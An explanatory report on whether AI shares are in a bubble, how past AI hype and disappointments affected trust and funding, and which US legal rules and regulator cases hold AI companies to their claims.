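In September 2025 a record 58% of fund managers called global shares overvalued, yet their technology holdings rose to the highest level in over a year, according to Lloyds Bank's *Fund managers pile into tech stocks despite record overvaluation fears* (2025). The managers who bought technology shares may partly have been different people from those who called shares overvalued, though one manager could sensibly do both.

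One reason fund managers may hold shares they think are overpriced is that clients compare their returns with an index. Suppose technology makes up a third of an index and rises 30% in a year while everything else stays flat. The index gains 10%, and a manager who owned no technology gains nothing. Clients may leave before a crash proves the manager right. Betting against the shares is even riskier, because the losses grow as long as the price keeps rising.

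A bubble can also pay enough to justify the risk. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, review the theory of "rational bubbles", which splits a share's price into a part that future profits justify and a bubble part. Investors will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to earn as much as other investments of similar risk. If they want 8% a year and see a 20% chance each year that the bubble part will vanish, it has to grow 35% in every year it survives, because 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. An investor who knows all this can still buy, hoping to sell to somebody else before the bubble part vanishes, though not every investor can sell in time.

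Many managers also thought any bubble was some way from bursting. In June 2026, 56% said AI stocks were in a "boom", when fear of missing out draws in more buyers, and only 21% said they had reached "euphoria", when valuations become extreme. Others expected the technology to make money. In November 2025, 53% said AI stocks were in a bubble and 53% said AI was already raising productivity, so at least 6% said both.

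### Executives, investors and the public

The nonprofit JUST Capital asked more broadly whether AI will be a net positive for society over the next five years. According to Interview Query's *New Research Says AI Hype Is Everywhere*, 93% of corporate leaders, 80% of investors and 58% of the public said it would. The article gives no sample sizes, so the exact gaps between the groups are uncertain. The 58% figure is also much higher than most American polls find on similar questions.

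Investors agreed with executives on AI's benefits but with the public on safety. Most investors and most of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, whereas many executives planned to spend between 1% and 5%. These answers don't measure what investors think AI shares are worth, because someone can expect AI to be very good for society and still refuse to pay 175 times a company's yearly profit for its shares.

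### A test for explosive prices

Some economists look for bubbles in the prices themselves. If the bubble part of a price must grow quickly to make up for the risk of a crash, then the price of a share in a bubble should climb faster and faster. The basic test fits this equation to past prices:

today's price = a constant + δ × yesterday's price + a random change

If δ is 1, the price wanders, and earlier gains don't make later ones larger. If δ is below 1, the price tends to drift back towards an average. If δ is above 1, the price is "explosive", because each rise makes the next one bigger. Ignoring the constant, a share with a δ of 1.01 would typically gain $1 a day at a price of $100 and $2 a day at $200.

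Economists estimate δ from a short stretch of data, then re-estimate it as they add each new day. The explosive period begins when the result crosses a threshold.

The standard version of the test, developed by the economist Peter Phillips and his colleagues, assumes that random price changes stay about the same size. But AI shares are much more volatile in some months than in others, and a few volatile weeks can look like the start of a bubble. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, the Cornell statisticians Sarkar and Wells (2026) designed a version that allows for changing volatility. They simulated prices with no bubble and set the threshold at a level that only a tenth of the simulations exceeded. They also required a share's test result to stay above the threshold for two months.

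They applied both versions to 12 companies. For 2022 to 2026, the standard test found explosive prices at 11 of them, all except Tesla. The new one found them at six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It found nothing at Apple, Microsoft or Amazon. These are the clearest episodes it dated:

| Share or index | Explosive period |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq index | April 1995 to September 2000; none in 2020–2026 |
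| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still going when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still going when the data ended |
| Micron | From October 2025, still going when the data ended |

The dates are less precise than they look. Elsewhere in the same paper, Nvidia's episode runs from January to August 2024. Sarkar and Wells also calculated 95% confidence intervals for δ, and only Micron's lay entirely above 1.

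### What the test can't show

A rise that profits fully justify can also look explosive. By the paper's formula, a share with 1,000 trading days of data, or about four years, crosses the threshold at a δ of roughly 1.0007. A price that rose smoothly by 19% a year would get there. If the company's profits had grown at the same rate, its shares would be no more expensive relative to profits than before. (Real prices are bumpier, and this calculation assumes that the test uses prices and not their logarithms, as the paper's description suggests.)

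Sarkar and Wells find their Nvidia dates convincing partly because the episode began after the company reported unexpectedly good results in November 2023. Such results are a good reason for a share price to rise, so the match suggests that the test detects real turning points but makes it less likely that those turning points are bubbles.

The test is also a poor guide to when to sell. The paper dates the collapse of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but by its own figures the shares were at $147 that November, up from about $18 in January 2023. "Collapse" here means that the price stopped accelerating. The test signalled a bubble in the Nasdaq in April 1995, when the index was a little over 800. Even at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, the index was above 1,100.

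A negative result also doesn't prove that there is no bubble. In one set of simulations, the test detected 98% of bubbles that began early in the data and lasted a while, but in some cases where the bubble began halfway through, it detected only 64%. So the result for the Nasdaq is mildly reassuring at best.

Wang and Chen suggest also comparing a share's price directly with an estimate of what its future profits are worth. The gap is closer to what people mean by a bubble, but its accuracy depends on the profit forecast. A large gap could mean that buyers are foolish or that the forecaster left something out, so Wang and Chen recommend using several methods together.

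### Spending and revenue

People who see a bubble can point to how much revenue the data centers need. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will be about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. If the 2026 purchases last five years and investors want a 10% annual return, those purchases alone have to bring in about $202 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $107 billion, before any costs. Cloud companies also rent computers to other AI users and use AI in their own products, so the labs don't have to cover the whole amount, but the gap is still large.

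Borrowing makes the risk worse because a disappointment would hurt lenders as well as shareholders. In November, 38% of fund managers said a credit crisis was most likely to begin in hyperscalers' bonds, and 30% said private credit, which is lending by investment funds. Bank of America also surveys credit investors, who buy companies' debt. Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 23% of those who buy safer bonds called an AI bubble their biggest concern in February 2026, up from 9% in December.

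However, AI companies have real revenue, and it has been growing very fast. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept up their third-quarter growth for two more quarters, their combined revenue would reach around $230 billion a year. The biggest companies in the boom are also very profitable, unlike many internet companies of the late 1990s. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centers.

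Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of demand for AI than they appear. Most of them are already counted in the hyperscalers' capital spending, and some of the money comes from labs in which Nvidia has invested. The sales would fall if hyperscalers decided they had overbuilt. The labs' revenue from customers is better evidence. Investors who see a bubble and those who don't can agree on all these figures and still disagree about how long the growth will last.

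They may also be talking about different companies. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in areas such as highly valued private labs, AI applications that make little profit, and speculative data centers. They consider the big listed infrastructure companies, including chipmakers, fairly well supported by revenue. Yet Sarkar and Wells found most of their explosive prices among chipmakers. The two methods measure different things, and a test that needs daily share prices can't be used on private labs or most startups, where Wang and Chen see much of the danger.

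### Warnings from the IMF and the Bank of England

In October 2025 the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the valuations of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched. In December it added that American shares were close to their most expensive since the dot-com bubble, and that lenders' losses in a crash would grow as AI companies borrowed more. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund warned that a reversal in AI investment could disrupt global growth, InvestorDaily reports.

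These institutions are responsible for assessing what would happen to banks and economies if prices fell, which they can do without knowing whether prices will fall. They also have good reason to err on the side of warning, since people blame them far more for missing a crash than for warning of one that never came. Their warnings help describe the possible damage, but they add little to what investors already know about how likely a fall is.

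### Overpriced shares and working technology

A technology can succeed while the people who bought its shares lose most of their money. British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s, and railway shares then fell by about two-thirds from their 1845 peak. Even so, Britain had roughly three times as much track in 1850 as in 1844.

Cisco is a closer comparison for the chipmakers, because it sold the equipment that carried internet traffic and made good profits. Its shares peaked at about $80 in March 2000 and lost almost 90% of their value by late 2002. Over the next 25 years the internet became what its promoters had promised, and Cisco's yearly revenue tripled. But buyers in 2000 had paid far too much, and the shares didn't pass their old peak until December 2025.

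So AI models could keep improving while AI shares are overpriced, and a fall in the shares wouldn't show that AI doesn't work. AI chips become outdated within a few years, though, whereas trains could use Britain's railway track for generations after the crash. If AI companies have overbuilt, the buildings and power connections will keep much of their usefulness, but a good part of the money will have gone on equipment that is soon outdated.

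## What happens to trust when AI falls short of what was announced?

AI users complain loudly when a product falls short of its announcement, but there is little sign that many stop using it. Disappointment did AI the most lasting damage in the late 1980s, when government funders and corporate customers stopped paying for it. Hardly anyone has measured trust before and after a letdown, so most of the evidence comes from budgets, sales and online comments.

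### The perceptron and the Lighthill report

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network created by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The program learned on its own to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

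In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, couldn't do. Most AI researchers already preferred symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that a leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Today's chatbots are neural networks, so the researchers who wrote off the approach concluded too much from its early failures.

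The leaders of symbolic AI made promises just as large. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do every human job in an organization within "much less than 25 years".

In the usual history, broken promises like these caused an AI winter from about 1974 to 1980 and another after 1987. The first is usually blamed on a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, in which the mathematician James Lighthill attacked the idea of a general science of machine intelligence. The AAAI chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* also describes repeated hype cycles and winters in the field.

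Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that only the second AI winter was real. The research council had evidently already lost faith in one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and commissioned the Lighthill report to justify ending its support. It is unclear whether the report affected funding anywhere else. American AI labs did face new restrictions from 1973, but Haigh attributes them to a law that barred ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from paying for work without a direct military use. Congress passed the law because of concerns about military influence over universities after the Vietnam War, not because AI had disappointed.

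SIGART, the main American society for people interested in AI, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter, membership had almost tripled to 3,500. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

These figures are good evidence that interest in AI didn't collapse. An AI winter also involves a fall in funding, but the figures are weaker evidence about that, and Haigh gives no funding total. He accepts that a few elite labs probably suffered. Their researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, which may be why people remember the decade as bad for everybody.

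### The expert-systems bust

Expert systems were programs that imitated a specialist by following rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules, and corrected them when they failed on test cases. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON, which started with 480 rules, to turn customers' orders into plans for building their machines. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

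Governments joined in because they were afraid of Japan, which had announced an ambitious program to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, campaigned for a large American response. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce self-driving military vehicles.

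At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that expectations for AI were too high. He described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed, every startup went under and nobody could get money for anything called AI. He said some people were already calling this an "AI winter".

DARPA gave up on its vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money to other kinds of computing. Haigh attributes this partly to disappointing results and partly to general budget cuts. Companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed specialists to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other firms could afford that. The industry collapsed, and by 2010 the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak.

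Even this winter was not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Whose trust was lost?

In the AI winters, the people whose loss of trust mattered were a small number of officials and corporate managers, so we can learn little from that history about how the general public reacts to a disappointment.

These customers didn't necessarily lose trust, either. DEC's system worked. A manager could believe everything DEC said about it and still decide that a similar one would cost too much to maintain. The same may be true of some companies that abandon AI projects now.

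Haigh argues that early AI depended so heavily on its funders because a few labs did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and had almost nothing to sell. A few leading labs still do most of the work and need expensive computers, but hundreds of millions of people now use their products, and a government agency couldn't end the field by changing its mind, as one nearly did in the 1980s. Losing investors' confidence could still do great harm to a company like OpenAI, which spends more than twice what it earns.

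### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Sam Altman had been promoting it for months, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025), and at the launch he compared it to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Free ChatGPT users were also to have access.

Users quickly posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at Edinburgh, pointed to one where it couldn't draw and label a map of North America, according to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*. OpenAI had also shown a bar chart at the launch in which some lower scores had much taller bars than higher scores. Notebookcheck reports that Altman called it a "mega chart screwup" and that the company corrected the figures.

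A fault in the product caused some of the trouble. GPT-5 was a set of models, some quick and some slower but better at reasoning, with a switch that routed each question to one of them. The switch broke for part of the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The fault can't be the whole explanation, because the quick model was not much of an improvement even when the switch worked, as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) pointed out.

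OpenAI had also removed older models, including GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warmth. Within a day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, double their usage limits and make it clearer which model was answering.

The best measurement of the reaction comes from Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*. They collected 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025, used a language model to label those about a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative, and compared the shares in equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the positive share fell by 3.5 percentage points and the negative share rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mainly because of fewer complaints rather than more enthusiasm.

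Many of the complaints were about losing GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring it back. Some users said its sudden removal had damaged their business, and others said they had lost a companion. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. A larger study of the same campaign, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified 15.3% of about 57,000 posts as mainly about how OpenAI had handled the dispute and whether people could trust the company.

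The GPT-5 launch is therefore a poor test of what happens when a company exaggerates. OpenAI overpromised, launched a faulty product and took away a popular one in the same week, and the Reddit figures combine the reactions to all three.

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o holding a spoken conversation and seeing through a camera, but most people couldn't use those features at first. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality jumped by 19.4 points, the largest change Rahimzadeh and colleagues found in any topic. Yet the overall reaction was mixed, because many people were excited by what they had seen. Users seem to have minded waiting for something new less than losing something they already had.

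The most negative shift came after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when the negative share rose by 16 points. Few people thought R1 was worse than advertised. It attracted so many users that the service kept failing. Posts about it rose from 119 to 2,253.

That increase also reveals a weakness of the method. With 19 times as many people posting, most of them weren't in the earlier sample, so the average post could change without anyone changing their mind. Reddit users are also more interested in technology than most people, and those with a complaint have more reason to post.

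Investors showed no sign of losing confidence in OpenAI over GPT-5. In October 2025, two months after the launch, they bought shares from employees at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion that spring.

### Apple's missing Siri features

Apple's case is simpler, because the company advertised something that it didn't deliver. It demonstrated a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, in June 2024 and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

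Customers sued Apple, arguing that its advertisements had led them to pay more for their phones than they otherwise would have, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million, less than its average daily profit, without admitting wrongdoing. Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026) reports that buyers of eligible iPhones in the United States were to get between $25 and $95.

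Shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service brought a separate case over billions of dollars in stock-market losses. Apple replied that blaming fraud for "temporary price drops" was an unsupported leap, according to AppleInsider. As with Citrini's essay, it is hard to prove what moved a share price when there was plenty of other news at the time.

Phone sales are better evidence of what customers thought. In the newsletter *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Nusca (2025) attributed weak iPhone 16 sales partly to the slow arrival of the AI features. But the iPhone 17 outsold the iPhone 16 by 14% in its first ten days in the United States and China, even though the new Siri still wasn't ready. In May 2026, AppleInsider expected the new Siri in that year's software update, about two years after the demonstration.

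The base iPhone 17 had a better chip, screen and camera and more storage for the same price. Buyers apparently cared more about these improvements than about the broken promise. Their purchases don't show that they trusted Apple's next AI announcement, since a person can stop believing a company's advertisements and still like its phones.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. Several OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

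Bloom replied that this was a "dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff apologized.

The phrase "found solutions" was ambiguous, and it was accurate only in the sense of finding them in existing papers. The Decoder reports that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers who used the phrase, knew what GPT-5 had done. Bloom thought this literature search was useful enough without the exaggeration, because papers on a problem can be scattered across many fields and use different terms.

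The correction came quickly because the claim was so specific. Anyone could look up the ten problems, and the person who knew most about their status was online. A vaguer claim, such as a promise of PhD-level intelligence, is much harder to refute.

### When the claims came true

Seven months later, OpenAI had a real solution. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would always be less than *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough. The model found arrangements that reach *n*^(1+δ) for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of *n*, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be as large as 0.014.

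OpenAI handled this announcement differently. Outside mathematicians had already checked the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper about it. One was Bloom, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by two computer scientists. Bloom asked himself whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new and answered with "a moderated yes". Smithsonian Magazine mentioned the previous October's embarrassment and wrote that OpenAI seemed to have been more careful this time.

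Bloom didn't need to trust OpenAI to accept the result, because he could read the proof. A company with a bad record can win back belief in a particular claim by letting its critics check it, but most of what AI companies promise is much harder to check than mathematics. People buying shares or office software rarely get evidence as conclusive as a proof.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* (홍, 2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and a mathematician at Anthropic had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

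Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that the companies were using famous problems as a benchmark and rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. They wrote that a solved problem is only a stand-in for mathematicians' real goal, which is understanding.

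More than 7,000 people had signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" by September 18, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in that piece, replying that mathematicians have often had to learn to understand new kinds of proof, including computer proofs. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the criticism of the companies but said that mathematicians had neglected their own students and ideas too.

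Relations got worse after OpenAI released another batch of solutions on October 6. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics, a new group of mathematicians, accused the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). OpenAI claimed the support of an advisory group, but the statement pointed out that this group had told AI companies not to try advanced problems on their internal models.

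These mathematicians came to think better of OpenAI's technology but worse of its conduct. A well-known 1995 paper on trust in organizations, by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, explains how both can happen by dividing trust into beliefs about another party's ability, goodwill and integrity. In October 2025 mathematicians doubted what GPT-5 could do and whether OpenAI described it honestly. A year later few doubted the model's ability, and the complaints were about OpenAI's goodwill and integrity. Terence Tao, one of the 25, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. He now thought the companies were racing to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society", according to Howlett in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

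In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president about the dangers of rapid AI progress. Green (2026) explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismiss such warnings as company hype, but mathematicians could see the progress for themselves. Tao supported the letter but couldn't sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. Excluding people with industry ties makes the signatories better witnesses than company employees, at least about mathematics. Their expertise doesn't extend as clearly to whether AI threatens humanity.

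### Why the same product pleases one person and disappoints another

Marketing researchers explain disappointment with expectation-disconfirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in 1980. According to the theory, customers judge a product partly by comparing it with what they expected. A chatbot that does seven out of ten tasks correctly will please someone who expected five and annoy someone who expected nine.

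Expectations can also help a product, because people tend to see what they were told they would see. A simple version of Oliver's model includes both effects:

satisfaction = *a* × expectation + *b* × (performance − expectation)

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5. If performance is seven, the person who expected five has a satisfaction of 2.0 and the person who expected nine has only 0.8, so exaggeration has backfired. But if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, the scores are 2.9 and 4.1, and exaggeration has worked. So under this theory, overselling hurts only if the disappointment lowers satisfaction more than the promise raises it, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether it does.

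In a 2020 experiment for *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues described the same chatbot to some people as a highly competent assistant and to others as something more like a toddler. Human operators secretly wrote all the replies, without knowing which description each person had read. People who had expected less rated the chatbot higher afterwards and were more willing to keep using it. But a separate group, asked which chatbot they would like to try, preferred the ones that sounded competent.

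A company may therefore gain customers by exaggerating and then lose some of them. If it mainly needs many new users to show investors, it could benefit from exaggerating even though customers are less satisfied. However, the experiment involved one short conversation, and people who use a chatbot every day have time to forget what the advertisement said.

### The AI-washing experiment

An experiment on false claims about AI seems at first to show that exaggeration does no harm. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a made-up company. Half read that the company claimed to use AI, and half that it claimed not to. Everyone then imagined falling ill and getting less money than they had expected. Finally, they learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate the payment. That made four groups of about 100 people,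 who rated the company from 1 (bad) to 7 (good):

| | The company used AI | The company didn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| It claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

Companies that secretly used AI scored 1.27 points lower than companies that truthfully said they didn't use it. The effect size, *d*, was 0.97, which means the gap was almost as large as the typical spread of ratings within a group. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The effect on people's willingness to renew their policy was just below that threshold, at 0.78. Companies that falsely claimed to use AI scored about the same as those that truthfully claimed to, so Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla concluded that the false claims had no effect.

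That conclusion depends on the comparison. Companies that falsely claimed to use AI scored almost a full point lower than honest companies that didn't use it, so by that comparison pretending did hurt them. Similarly, most of the penalty for secret use seems to be for using AI at all. Among companies that used it, those that lied scored only 0.37 points lower than those that told the truth. Only the honest companies without AI stand out, and the simplest reading is that people who have just lost money on a claim don't like to hear about AI in connection with their health insurance.

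The experiment also tested claims about whether a company *uses* AI, whereas the labs exaggerate what their AI *can do*. Policyholders don't buy insurance to get AI, and some may have been relieved to learn that a computer hadn't decided their case. But someone who buys a chatbot because it is supposed to work like an expert doesn't get what they paid for if it can't. To test how that affects trust, researchers would have to sell people a product with an inflated description, let them use it for weeks, and see whether they believed the company's next claim.

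### Does use continue when trust falls?

ChatGPT kept growing after the trouble with GPT-5. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in early August 2025 and 800 million in early October. Some people had vowed on Reddit and X to cancel their subscriptions. Only OpenAI knows how many did, but others more than replaced any who left.

The evidence that use can rise while trust falls is clearer among programmers. In the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. The survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, and some employers insist that their staff use AI. Still, at least 30% of respondents in 2025 must have both distrusted the tools' accuracy and used them or planned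 to.

Anol Bhattacherjee's 2001 study of online banking customers suggests why. He adapted Oliver's theory to software and found that whether people intended to keep using a service depended on how useful they thought it was as well as how satisfied they were. A disappointed user may stay because the product still saves time, or because the alternatives are no better.

People sometimes abandon a useful tool after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people bet on forecasts by either a person or a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Participants could switch freely, though, which is harder for a programmer whose whole team works with an AI tool.

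Studies that follow trust over several years are rare. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Aria Pessianzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined almost three years of Reddit discussions and found that expressions of trust and distrust stayed nearly balanced, with shifts around major releases. Like the GPT-5 figures, these results come from whoever chose to post at the time. American polls have a similar limitation because most sample new people each year and few cover a particular product's failure.

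Even a well-measured fall in trust wouldn't always be bad. If a tool gets 80% of answers right and its users believe it gets 95% right, they will check too little of its work. A disappointment that lowers their estimate to 80% makes them better at using it. Disappointment harms them only if their estimate falls too far, say to 50%, and they stop using a tool that would have helped.

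## What holds AI companies to their claims?

Under American law, a company is much more likely to be penalized for a false statement about what its product does today than for a forecast that doesn't come true. The rules are loosest for private companies and strictest for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Regulators have brought most of their AI cases against small firms, so testers, forecasters and academics do much of the checking of what the leading labs say.

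### Private companies

The head of a private lab can predict almost anything in an interview. The main legal limit is anti-fraud law, which applies to private share sales as well as public ones. An investor who sues usually has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled people about an important fact, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money. Courts generally dismiss complaints about vague enthusiasm, and a forecast the speaker sincerely believed is hard to call fraud.

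Telling investors that superintelligence is a few thousand days away is therefore fairly safe for an executive, but showing them a contract that doesn't exist is not. The risk in reporting annualized revenue is somewhere in between, because a company can choose a flattering definition and still report the result accurately.

### Going public

A company can't offer shares to the public until it has filed its registration statement, or S-1. Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* explains that lawyers call a breach of this rule "gun jumping". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview that excites investors about a coming listing can count as an offer. Days before Google listed in August 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with its founders. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made the company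 legally responsible for the text.

These limits still let a lab advertise its chatbot to customers and sound out large investors before it files. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies say more in their ordinary business communications around the time of an offering, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). The lawyers Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg write in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that the whole package of proposals could be the most significant reform of offerings in over 20 years.

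Liability for the registration statement is a stronger check than the limits on promotion. If the document misstates an important fact, or misleads by leaving one out, buyers can sue, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly.

Anthropic sold about 1.13 billion shares to the public at $83 each. If its registration statement had contained a serious error that pushed the price down to $60, buyers could have claimed up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total. No blog post exposes a company to that much liability, which is a good reason to trust a figure in a prospectus more than a leaked one.

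### Why forecasts disappear from a prospectus

A 1995 law gives companies that are already listed special protection for "forward-looking statements", which include forecasts, plans and targets. The protection can cover a statement like "we expect revenue to double next year", but not a claim about past results like "revenue doubled last year". Investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The warnings have to be specific to the company, according to Securities Law Blog. Even without them, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

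The law excludes forecasts "made in connection with an initial public offering", according to the text on GovInfo, the government's document site. The usual justification is that a company new to the stock market has no public record to check its forecasts against, so investors rely heavily on what it tells them.

A company going public still has some defenses. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) lists an older SEC rule, which protects forecasts in official filings if they were made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. It also lists the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which judges can find that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone. Both offer less certain protection than the 1995 law, so most companies leave their forecasts out.

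The law professor Amanda Rose argues that the exclusion harms reasonable investors by preventing nearly all public projections around IPOs. Anthropic's listing somewhat supports this argument, because the value of the shares depended heavily on 2027 revenue, which buyers had to guess. But a company that wants a high price for its shares has a strong reason to make its forecasts too optimistic, so publishing them might not have helped much.

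### After the listing

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and shorter reports every quarter, and it must announce major events promptly. It also can't give important financial information to favored investors without telling everyone else. The legal risk from any single statement is lower than in an IPO, because investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, and the protection for forecasts now applies. But regular reporting lets anyone compare the company's results with its earlier promises.

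On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that three groups representing financial advisers and analysts objected that this would widen information gaps and raise costs. With half-yearly reports, outsiders would have had to wait until after the end of 2026 to see Anthropic's growth slow in the third quarter.

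### The AI-washing cases

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. SEC (2024) announced settlements over such claims with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024. That September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The table covers these cases and the main later ones.

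| Company | Claim | What regulators found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI used collective data to pick companies "about to make it big" | It didn't have that ability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its service was "the world's first robot lawyer" | It hadn't tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
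| Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine (FTC, 2024) | AI would help customers earn money from online shops | The promised income rarely appeared | Bans on similar business and loss of assets |
| accessiBe (FTC, 2025) | Its AI could make any website meet accessibility standards | It couldn't | $1 million |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with most orders | No fine |
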